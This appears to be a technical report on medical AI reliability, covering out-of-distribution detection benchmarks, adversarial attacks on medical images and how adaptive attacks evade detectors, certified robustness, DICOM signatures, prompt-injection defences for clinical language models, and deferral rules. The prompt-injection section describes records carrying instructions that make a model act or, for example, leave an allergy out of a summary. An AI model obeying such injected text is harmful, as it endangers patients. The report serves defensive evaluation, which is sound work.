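Σᵣ describes how the errors vary on familiar images, so an error counts for more in a feature that the autoencoder normally rebuilds well. Among the tissue images the researchers examined, unfamiliar ones stood out most in the directions where errors normally vary little.

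### How the detectors did on medical images

Researchers had developed and compared most of these methods on everyday photographs. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 of them on 14 medical datasets from three fields. They trained one model to tell dividing cells from lookalikes on tissue slides, one to name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one to recognise Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI scans. They then sorted the other images by how much these differed from the training data.

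| Field | Shifted in-distribution | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Other scanners | Other cancers, including some from dogs | Cervical cells, breast needle samples |
| Surgical video | Smoke in the picture | Other instruments, including robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Brain scans | Another scanner or MRI setting | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

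The model's classes still apply to images in the shifted in-distribution group, so its answers may still be right. Gutbrod and colleagues ranked the methods on near-OOD images, which they consider the most likely to lead to misdiagnosis if undetected. The table shows the AUROC for separating familiar from near-OOD images.

| Method | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
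| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Residual | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Residual measures how far an image's features extend in directions where training images hardly vary, and ViM combines this with the energy score. Methods that use features did clearly better than methods that use only the model's output, which did about as well as guessing.

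One reason is that the surgical model was more confident on unfamiliar images. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar videos of gallbladder surgery and 94% on videos of robotic surgery in pigs. It seems to have used "grasper" for instruments that fitted no other class. The output-based methods had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the pig videos, so they usually ranked the pig surgery as more familiar than the gallbladder surgery.

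Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the all-layer Mahalanobis method's apparently excellent result is potentially misleading. The method uses early layers, which pick up differences in colour and texture, and most of the near-OOD images came from other scanners or hospitals. It separated one set of tissue images almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and hospital had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. The test with only one change is more relevant to a hospital, because its next patient with an unlisted disease will usually be on the same scanner as everyone else.

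The method also learned its layer weights from both familiar and unfamiliar images. The researchers tuned the other methods' settings on separate images from the same near-OOD datasets. A hospital that can't predict which unfamiliar images it will receive would probably get worse results.

Far-OOD images were sometimes harder to detect than near-OOD ones. On surgical video, the late-layer Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.76 for near-OOD images but only 0.51 for far-OOD images of bowel polyps and cataract surgery. Changes of scanner could also be hard to detect. On tissue slides, the same method detected them with an AUROC of 0.59, so it might miss a change like the one that disrupted the mammography thresholds in Hungary.

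Methods that use the model's output did better on ImageNet's everyday photographs, while methods that use its features did better on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest this is because medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their features form tighter groups. ViM, which uses both output and features, came closest to working well on both kinds of image, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on near-OOD medical images and 0.72 on ImageNet.

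Even within medicine, the ranking of detection methods depends on the network. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 existing methods on images from inside the digestive tract, treating healthy anatomy as familiar and disease or polyp removal as unfamiliar. On one dataset, Mahalanobis distance came last with a convolutional network, at 0.84, and first with a vision transformer, at 0.95. A developer therefore can't choose a method from a ranking without testing it on their own network.

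### Features from other networks, and examples of what to reject

A detector can use features from a model other than the diagnostic one. Di Salvo and colleagues used a general-purpose vision transformer, without training it on the medical task, and tested it on the same split of tissue images as OpenMIBOOD. Nearest neighbours reached 0.80 on the near-OOD images, compared with 0.62 in OpenMIBOOD, and a late-layer Mahalanobis method reached 0.84, compared with 0.63. The two studies differ in other ways, including the version of the Mahalanobis method, but the gap is much larger than the differences between most detectors. It may arise because a model trained only to recognise dividing cells discards details that distinguish one cancer from another.

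MaRS improved only slightly on the best existing method. Its average AUROC over five tests was 0.860, against 0.853 for that method and 0.816 for an ordinary autoencoder. It separated children's chest X-rays from adults' with an AUROC of 0.94, though a correct age entry in the file would also separate them perfectly. On skin images, where the familiar lesions did not come from pigment cells and the unfamiliar ones did, its AUROC was 0.59, the best of any method tested but not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

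*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ZIO, a detector that uses a foundation model trained on slides and written descriptions together. For each familiar cancer, ZIO averages the features of one example slide with those of phrases that name the disease. It flags any new slide that resembles none of these averages. The researchers tested it on more than 14,700 slides, mostly with the two most common lung cancers as the familiar classes.

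ZIO's AUROC was almost 1.00 for slides with a different type of stain, 0.99 for a type of brain cancer and about 0.95 for breast cancer. For rare lung cancers it fell to 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the best rival method reported for that test. For non-cancerous lung tissue it was about 0.97. However, the familiar slides in these lung tests came from one collection and the unfamiliar ones from others. Since pathology foundation models can recognise where a slide was made, ZIO may have separated the slides partly by source rather than by disease.

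ZIO beat all 40 rival methods on average, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. The researchers ran the rivals on an image network that they had adapted to read lists of features, which they admit is unusual in pathology. ZIO's results also depend on which example slide the developer picks. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slides, it missed an average of 23% of one set of breast cancers, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across random choices of slide.

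Another approach is to train the detector on examples of what it should reject. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, started with a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The model usually outlined something even when the scan showed no lung cancer. Their detector, RF-Deep, takes features from the area around each outline and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. RF-Deep can learn from as few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 unfamiliar ones.

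On chest scans of patients with a blood clot in the lung, RF-Deep had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance on the same network's features. Both were almost perfect on scans of kidney cancer and healthy abdomens. The examples therefore helped most when the unfamiliar scans resembled the familiar ones.

The researchers also tested two kinds of scan that RF-Deep had not trained on. Its AUROC was 0.97 for breast cancer and 0.95 for COVID-19, compared with 0.96 and 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance. The COVID-19 test was not fully independent, because RF-Deep had trained on scans of patients without COVID-19 from the same imaging project. RF-Deep also missed 64% of the COVID-19 scans on which the model had outlined only a small area, and doctors would probably find small false tumours the hardest to dismiss.

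*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that when developers tune an energy detector on examples of unfamiliar images, its ideal solution is equivalent to that of an ordinary classifier separating those examples from the familiar images. This suggests that such a detector is well suited to predictable mistakes, such as abdominal scans sent to a lung model, but offers less assurance against a disease that nobody thought to include in the examples.

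Models that link images with text have not solved the problem either. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues) found that models specialised in one medical field were better at diagnosis but still bad at spotting unfamiliar images. FLAIR, an eye model, had an AUROC of 0.94 for recognising the diseases it was asked about, but only 0.54 for flagging images of other eye diseases as unfamiliar and 0.42 for flagging images of the same diseases taken with another type of camera. A general model could not diagnose the eye images but flagged everyday photographs as unfamiliar almost perfectly.

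Adding clinical detail to the text descriptions raised FLAIR's result for the other camera from 0.42 to 0.88. But one version of the same approach, used with a model that reads chest images, had an AUROC of 0.13 for everyday photographs, which means it usually ranked them as more familiar than the chest images. Ju and colleagues found that no method was best for every kind of change. For now, a simple check for the wrong kind of picture is still worth running before a more sophisticated detector.

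### When unfamiliar images are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of images that are unfamiliar, but the chance that a flagged image is actually unfamiliar does. Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The table compares two possible settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images caught | 95 of 100 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
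| Familiar images wrongly flagged | 3,960 of 9,900 (40%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |
| Total flags | 4,055 | 555 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.3% | 10.8% |
| Unfamiliar images missed | 5 | 40 |

With the sensitive setting, the system would withhold its answer on two in five images, which removes much of the reason for having it. With the strict setting, about nine in ten flags would still be false alarms, and 40 unfamiliar images would get an ordinary-looking answer.

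Many papers would report both settings as an "FPR95" of 40%. This is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so its meaning depends on which images count as positive. If the unfamiliar images are positive, it is the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, as in the sensitive setting. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan use the opposite definition, the share of unfamiliar scans missed when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones, as in the strict setting. OpenMIBOOD's description mixes the two definitions, so it is unclear what its average FPR95 of 51% for the late-layer Mahalanobis method on near-OOD images would mean for a hospital. Under either definition, that detector would do worse than the ones in the table.

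Flags for grossly wrong images can be much more reliable. A detector that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged one familiar image in 1,000 would raise about 110 flags, 91% of them correct. VUNO's retinal check was similarly accurate. A hospital could therefore let software automatically reject the wrong kind of image, but treat a flag for an unfamiliar disease as weak evidence.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, try to improve a detector after installation by spending a little of clinicians' time. As images arrive, the software finds the cut-off that best divides past scores into a low and a high group. In this system, low scores mean unfamiliar. It asks a clinician about images just above the cut-off, where an unfamiliar image is most likely to pass as familiar, and it stores the features of each image they review. It then adjusts the score s of later images:

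new score = s + 0.08 × (δ + H)

Here δ is the image's similarity to the closest confirmed familiar image minus its similarity to the closest confirmed unfamiliar one. H is normally 0. If the image is very similar to a confirmed one, H becomes +1 when the closest match is familiar and −1 when it is unfamiliar.

When clinicians reviewed 5% of images, the average AUROC on four sets of skin and tissue images rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and FPR95 fell from 73% to 60%. If FPR95 here means the share of unfamiliar images missed, the system would catch about 40 of every 100 unfamiliar images at the strict setting, instead of 27. Much of that improvement came from one set of bowel tissue images, where FPR95 fell from 51% to 22%. On breast tissue, it fell by only one percentage point.

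Choosing images carefully helped less than the clinicians' answers did. When the software picked images at random but adjusted the scores in the same way, the average FPR95 was 63%, close to the 60% with careful selection. On one set of skin images, most of the AUROC gain came from reviewing the first 1% of images.

Ye and colleagues used the datasets' own labels instead of clinicians in the experiment, so every answer came immediately and was as accurate as the labels. Unfamiliar images may also have been much more common than in a clinic, since in one dataset 158 of the 198 skin conditions counted as unfamiliar. If only 1% of a hospital's images were unfamiliar, reviewing 500 out of 10,000 at random would turn up about five of them. CHILD would find more if its selection worked well, but it would still have few confirmed examples to compare new images with.

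### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a detector that perfectly identified unfamiliar images would flag some that the diagnostic model gets right, and accept some familiar ones that it gets wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers test these detectors on the wrong task. Developers say they want to catch a model's mistakes, but the usual test scores a detector on how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If a model that distinguishes apes from bears correctly labels a new breed of ape, the detector loses marks for accepting the answer. It gains marks for accepting a familiar picture of a bear that the model has labelled "ape".

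When Jaeger and colleagues instead measured how many errors got through, the maximum softmax probability was the best method overall. In OpenMIBOOD, the same method performed close to guessing. These results are compatible because a model's confidence can help detect when it has confused two known classes but be of little help in detecting an image that belongs to neither.

Bungert and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four biomedical tasks. They measured the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over all confidence cut-offs. With the softmax method on skin lesions, this average was 0.5% for familiar images, 0.8% for images from new clinics and 49% for kinds of lesion absent from the training data. Flagging the new kinds of lesion would have prevented many errors, but flagging every image from the new clinics would have withheld mostly correct answers.

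None of the nine methods compared reliably prevented these silent failures. For the new kinds of lesion, the silent failure rate was at least 45% with every method. Results also varied between changes that seem alike. One method did best when the unfamiliar skin images came from a New York cancer centre but did badly when they came from a Barcelona hospital. A later section covers when a system should use its confidence to withhold an answer.

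Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors can't reliably identify unfamiliar images. Output-based methods measure whether the model is unsure which of its labels fits, and feature-based methods measure whether the image's features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the image came from outside the training distribution. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based method, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

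To see how much of this a better detector could fix, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. On a hard set of everyday photographs, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score, even with the largest network's features. Existing detectors scored lower still, largely because they also used irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

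Adding an "other" class helped only when the training examples resembled the images that later turned up. A network that had learned cups and skyscrapers as "other" could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar examples also lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on changed images of the classes it was supposed to recognise. A hospital model trained this way could become better at rejecting odd images but worse at reading scans from a new machine.

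The same objection applies to modelling the familiar images directly. Suppose a measurement x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 in familiar images and 2 in unfamiliar ones. Values of 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar images, so a detector based on rarity gives them the same score. But x = 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar images as among familiar ones, while x = −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar images. How likely an image is to be unfamiliar therefore also depends on what unfamiliar images look like, which the developer usually doesn't know.

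These arguments show that an OOD flag doesn't prove the model wrong, but the flag can still be useful. A novelty check flags images outside the range the developer tested, while an error check, such as a confidence score, flags answers that are likely to be wrong. If a patient's disease isn't on the model's list, every diagnosis the model can give is wrong, however confident it is, so a novelty check can catch errors that a confidence score misses. If two known diseases look alike, there is nothing novel to detect, but a confidence score may help.

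Images from a new scanner fall between these cases. Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that still works on such images to one that flags them. Gutbrod and colleagues respond that medical training data are often too scarce to build such a model, so detecting the change may do more good. They also found that a little smoke in a surgical video was hard to detect, probably because it often lay away from the instrument the model had to identify. Failing to flag the smoke in those frames may do no harm.

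A hospital can test whether a model works on images from a particular scanner by checking its answers on a labelled sample of them. If the accuracy and the balance between missed cases and false alarms remain acceptable, there is little reason to flag every image from that scanner. The hospital can't collect such a sample for a disease nobody has anticipated, so it has to rely on a detector, which may well miss the disease, or on a clinician who looks at the image independently.

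## Can a system detect or withstand an input made to deceive it?

Detectors catch nearly all standard attacks on medical images, but they do far worse against attacks designed to evade them. Training a model on attacked images makes it harder to fool, but can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. A digital signature reveals any change made to an image file after it was signed, however well hidden. Language models have no equally reliable protection, so hospitals depend more on limiting what the model can do.

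### Easy to attack and easy to detect

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, but the attacked images are also easier to detect. They trained classifiers for diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma. When the attacker had full access to the classifiers, the stronger attacks cut accuracy from around 90% to below 1% while changing each pixel by at most one of the 255 brightness steps.

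Fooling a classifier reportedly takes a smaller change to a medical image than to an everyday photograph, where attacks often need more than eight brightness steps. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the attacks on photographs had to produce one particular wrong label, while the medical classifiers had only two labels and any error would do. But later experiments that used the same attack on both kinds of image also found the medical images easier to attack. A change of about one brightness step left accuracy at 6% on brain MRI and about 25% on lung CT and mammograms, but 72% on small photographs of everyday objects.

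Ma and colleagues attribute medical models' vulnerability to deceptive inputs mainly to the network. Developers usually start with one built to sort everyday photographs into many categories, which is larger than a medical task with only two categories needs. A slight change to an image can sharply increase the error of such an oversized network. Medical images are also full of fine biological texture, which gives an attacker more places where a small change affects the score.

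The attacked images are easy to detect because their features don't resemble those of any genuine image. A genuine medical image produces a fairly simple pattern of features, but an attack disturbs that pattern widely, including in areas unrelated to the lesion.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020) give a more exact explanation in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. They prove that in a two-class network, every step of a standard attack pushes the final features in the same direction, so the steps add up. Suppose a feature lies between 0 and 1 in healthy images and between 2 and 3 in diseased ones. An attack on a healthy image keeps raising the score for "diseased", so it may push the feature past 3 to 8. The model becomes very confident, even though no genuine diseased image has a value of 8.

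Changing retinal photographs by at most one brightness step per pixel, with the changes chosen to raise the features of a late layer, increased the average feature value from 0.38 to 2.05. On everyday photographs, the average rose by only 0.07.

Ma and colleagues' simple detector used only these features and had an AUROC above 0.98 against all four attacks they tried, on all three kinds of image. Even when trained on only the simplest attack, it detected the other three perfectly. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks. But all four attacks were designed only to fool the diagnostic model, and Ma and colleagues expected stealthier ones to follow.

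### When the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it and the diagnostic model together. Yao and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs and chest radiographs. Five kinds of detector had an AUROC of about 0.99 or more against standard attacks, but only between 0.00 (a completely reversed ranking) and 0.82 against this one. The altered images still fooled the diagnostic model more than 90% of the time, and no pixel changed by more than one brightness step.

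The weakness that made attacks easy to detect also helps an attacker hide them. If small changes to an image can push its features far outside the normal range, they can also move those features to where a genuine image's would be.

An attacker with less knowledge does less well. Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew only the network's design, and allowed changes of up to four brightness steps. When the attack also had to evade the detectors, the share of retinal images that fooled one diagnostic model fell from 83% to 68%.

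In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 other defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them. Most gave no protection at all. Nearly all of the defences' designers had tried attacks meant to account for the defence, but many had reused an attack built to beat an earlier one.

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026) reached the same result for medicine, evading five advanced defences. The defences came from well-regarded conferences, and their designers had assumed that an attacker would not account for the defence, as Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) explain in an earlier version, *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. The designers of one defence claimed protection only against attackers without full access to the model,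 but it failed against those attackers too. The 2026 chapter is, by its own description, a qualitative study, so it shows that an informed attacker can beat these defences but gives less evidence of how often.

A hospital learns very little about how well a detector will catch attackers who try to evade it if the detector was tested only on attackers who ignored it. In a useful test, someone who knows how the defence works designs an attack specifically for it and has enough time to fail and try again. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace this work, because each defence has its own weak point.

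Designers still don't test whether their systems can detect or withstand deceptive inputs. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) presents a detector that adds a little random noise to an image and checks whether the model's answer changes sharply. The noise barely affects the answer for a genuine image, but it disrupts the carefully aligned pattern an attacker adds to deceive the model. On chest radiographs, brain MRI and retinal photographs, the detector caught about 95% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine images.

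The researchers conclude that nobody can design an attack that evades this detector, but they don't report trying to design one. Their conclusion is hard to accept without such a test, because Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard technique for attacking systems that rely on randomness. False alarms would also be a problem. If one image in 10,000 were altered, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real attack.

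### Training the model on attacked images

A developer can also try to make the model give the right answer on an attacked image. In adversarial training, software attacks the model throughout training, and the model learns from the attacked images with their correct labels. Dong and colleagues write this as a problem with two opposing goals:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

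The inner part is the usual attack, the change δ within the limit ε that most raises the error L. In the outer part, the developer chooses the model's internal numbers θ to make this worst-case error as small as possible on average (E) over the training images. Training takes much longer than usual because the software must search for a new attack every time it trains on an image. If the search takes ten steps, each training step needs about ten extra gradient calculations.

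Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a chest model can use two clues to detect a pneumothorax. Using only the visible edge of the lung, it is right for 90% of patients, and adding a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels raises that to 95%. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most two brightness steps can reverse the texture but can't hide the edge. Adversarial training would teach the model to ignore the texture, so it would be right 90% of the time with or without an attack. A hospital that reads 10,000 images a year would then have 500 more errors when there were no attacks, which would be worse overall unless attacks were common or exceptionally harmful.

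Researchers disagree about how much adversarial training lowers performance on ordinary images. Dong and colleagues write that it generally preserves performance, while Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that it often reduces it. Experiments with classifiers for cancer on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI showed that the effect depends heavily on ε. The table gives their accuracy before and during attack, and the largest improvement on attacked images after adversarial training.

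| Images | Unaltered | Under the worst attack | Largest gain from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 42.9 points |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 23.5% | 35.7 points |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 6.3% | 73.2 points |

These gains are substantial, but they shrank as the attacks got stronger. The ε used in training could be raised only so far in response, because beyond a certain size the models stopped learning properly and did badly on both attacked and unaltered images.

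A small attack may also help to identify images that a radiologist should read instead of the model, even if nobody has tampered with them. In the same experiments, removing the 20% of test images whose diagnosis was easiest to reverse raised the ordinary models' accuracy on the rest by about 4 to 6 percentage points.

Adversarial training has limits, but *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as one of the few defences to keep any advantage against attackers who adapt. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with a second defence were weaker than adversarial training alone. Another defence is to clean the image first, but Dong and colleagues point out that this could remove the informative part of a medical image, which may be only a few pixels.

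### What a certificate guarantees

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and takes the model's most common answer. To change that answer, an attacker would have to change the results for a large share of the noisy copies, and a small alteration can't do that.

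The guarantee takes the form of a certified radius R, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the calculation. The software uses its sample of noisy copies to work out a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often the model gives its most common answer. If p is above one half, the radius is:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

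Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts p into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. If p is one half or less, the software gives no answer. Because p comes from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the developer chooses that chance in advance.

With a σ of 0.25 and a p of 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so changing all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image by c gives a distance of 224c. The certificate therefore covers a uniform change of only 0.58/224, or about two-thirds of one brightness step. The two-step attack on the idealised chest model earlier in this report had a distance of 1.76, far outside the radius.

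To cover that attack with the same p, the developer would need a σ of about 0.76. Brightness runs only from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would hide most of the anatomy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which introduced this form of the guarantee, likewise reports that more noise gives a larger radius but lower accuracy. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies the method to models that outline structures in medical images.

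A certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the model misses a pneumothorax on the original radiograph, it will also miss it on the certified variations. For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. A hospital can't check whether a certified answer is correct for a new patient in this way, because it doesn't yet know the right answer.

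The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the radius. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes attacks that exceed that radius, remain imperceptible and still obtain a certificate for the wrong answer.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, show why limits on pixel changes may miss realistic alterations. They used an image generator to produce slightly different versions of chest radiographs. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the classifiers' AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, about as good as guessing or worse. Clinicians read 96% of these images as they had read the originals. When the classifiers looked for many diseases at once, clinicians' readings stayed the same for only 74% of images. The generator may have changed the visible disease in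 some of the others, so a different answer from the classifier wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### Checking whether the file has changed

Detectors, adversarial training and certificates all depend on how a model responds to an image's content. A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since someone signed it, regardless of what the image contains. Levy and colleagues recommend signatures and better security for hospital systems instead of the defences they broke. Mirsky, in *The Integrity of Medical AI*, also argues that conventional security protects better than algorithms designed to recognise attacks.

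To sign an image, the scanner's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the pixel data and encrypts the hash with a secret key. The software that receives the image decrypts the hash with a matching public key, calculates its own hash from the pixels and compares the two. Changing even one pixel by one brightness step produces a different hash. The check therefore detects both a faint attack pattern and a convincing artificial tumour, however natural the altered image looks.

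DICOM, the usual file format for medical images, already supports signatures. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the standard, defines an optional signature that shows that the pixels haven't changed since the scanner created the image. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also describes one that shows that the pixels are the same as those a technician or doctor saw when approving the image. Mirsky and colleagues had never seen signatures used in a hospital's image archive when they wrote about the artificial lung tumours in 2019. They also warn that a signature is useless unless the radiologist's viewing software checks it.

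Signatures are hard to keep valid as an image moves between systems. An archive may legitimately change how a file stores its numbers, which can invalidate a signature. NEMA's rules require such an archive to check the signatures it receives, remove any that its changes may have invalidated, and sign the data it was able to verify. The next system must then trust the archive as well as the scanner. An intruder who controlled the archive could alter an image and sign the altered version. An intruder could also delete the signature, which would attract no attention in a hospital that accepts unsigned images from outside.

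A signature also doesn't protect against changes made before signing, such as a patch in front of the camera, and it doesn't help with a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease. The dishonest dermatologist in the fraud scenario could alter a photograph and then sign it. An insurer would be better protected if the camera signed each photograph as it was taken and the dermatologist couldn't access the key. Signatures are most useful against an outsider who breaks into the network between the scanner and the radiologist.

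### Protecting a language model from the records it reads

A digital signature on a referral letter can show who sent it and that nobody has changed it since, but the sender may have written a malicious instruction in it. Developers therefore try to stop the model from obeying text in a record. Some mark the record as untrusted data and repeat the user's request after it. Others use a filter to block suspicious text or remove anything that looks like a command.

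These defences have the same weakness as the image detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get harmful answers. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence marked off untrusted text and another repeated the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

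A second kind of protection limits what the model can do. If a model that summarises letters has no access to the prescribing system, an injected instruction can't make it prescribe a drug. Software can also check each proposed action against the user's request, or hold it until a person approves. Goh and colleagues recommend both screening inputs and limiting the model in these ways, including requiring a clinician's approval before it changes a patient's record.

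*Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such protections work together and how much they interfere with ordinary work. The study tested 13 defences in 66 set-ups, including one with no defence, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The table shows some of the results for a fixed set of attacks.

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
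|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Markers around untrusted text, and fewer tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Checks on actions, and removal of command-like text | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Four defences together | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The set-up with four defences stopped every attack, mainly because the assistant could hardly do anything. It completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks. In most of the failures, the defences interfered with each other, for example when one reworded text that another needed to check. Fixing these conflicts raised the completion rate to 35%, less than half the rate without any defence. Action checks and command removal also slowed the assistant, raising the average time per task from 15 seconds to over 15 minutes.

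The extra defences didn't help against attackers who adapted. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each set-up, 8% succeeded against each of the two-defence set-up with fewer tools and the four-defence one. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, because Chen and colleagues allowed at most five attempts per task in their automated search, while Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on effort. A determined attacker would probably do better than 8%.

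The tasks didn't involve patient records, where the loss of usefulness could itself be a safety problem. A filter that removes command-like text might delete a discharge letter's request for a repeat blood test, and the patient might never have the test.

On this evidence, a hospital would do better to start with a few strict limits on the model's tools than to add as many filters as possible. But those limits don't control what the model writes. A model with no tools can still follow an injected instruction to leave an allergy out of a summary, and the doctor would notice only by comparing the summary with the original record.

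## When should a model withhold its answer?

A model should withhold its answer when the harm from its possible mistakes would, on average, outweigh the burden of asking a clinician to read the case. To apply this rule, a hospital has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is and know how likely it is. Seriousness is a matter of judgement, but likelihood is harder to determine because most ways of estimating it work well only on patients like those the developer tested the model on.

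### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who had worked on machines that read printed characters, published the rule in 1970. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of having a disease. The hospital counts a missed disease as 100 units of cost, a false alarm as 5 and a clinician's reading as 1. Assume for now that the clinician is always right. The system then has three options:

- Answering "normal" is wrong with probability p, so it costs 100p on average.
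- Answering "disease" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs 5(1 − p) on average.
- Deferring to the clinician always costs 1.

Chow's rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. "Normal" has a lower expected loss than deferring when 100p is less than 1, which means p is below 1%. "Disease" has a lower expected loss than deferring when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 80%. Between 1% and 80%, the system should defer.

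The range is lopsided because a missed disease carries 20 times the penalty of a false alarm. A model that is 97% confident in "normal" should still defer, since a 3% chance of missing the disease carries an expected penalty of 3 units and a reading carries a penalty of 1. A single confidence cut-off for both answers makes sense only if both errors carry the same penalty. If that penalty is 1 and the penalty for a reading is c, the system should answer when its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the cut-off is 0.8, and points out that the exact probability doesn't matter above the cut-off. A system would give the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96.

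*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the cost of a reading to vary from case to case. On a night with one radiologist on call, a reading might cost 3 units instead of 1, and the system should defer only when its predicted probability is between 3% and 40%. If a reading costs more than about 4.8 units, deferring is never worthwhile.

The table applies the original prices to 1,000 patients.

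| Patients | Probability of disease | Best action | Cost with deferral | Cost without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.2% | "Normal" | 140 | 140 |
| 250 | 10% | Defer | 250 | 1,125 |
| 50 | 90% | "Disease" | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | | | 415 | 1,290 |

Sending everyone to the clinician would cost 1,000, so using a model that must always answer is worse than using no model. Letting the same model defer is much better than either.

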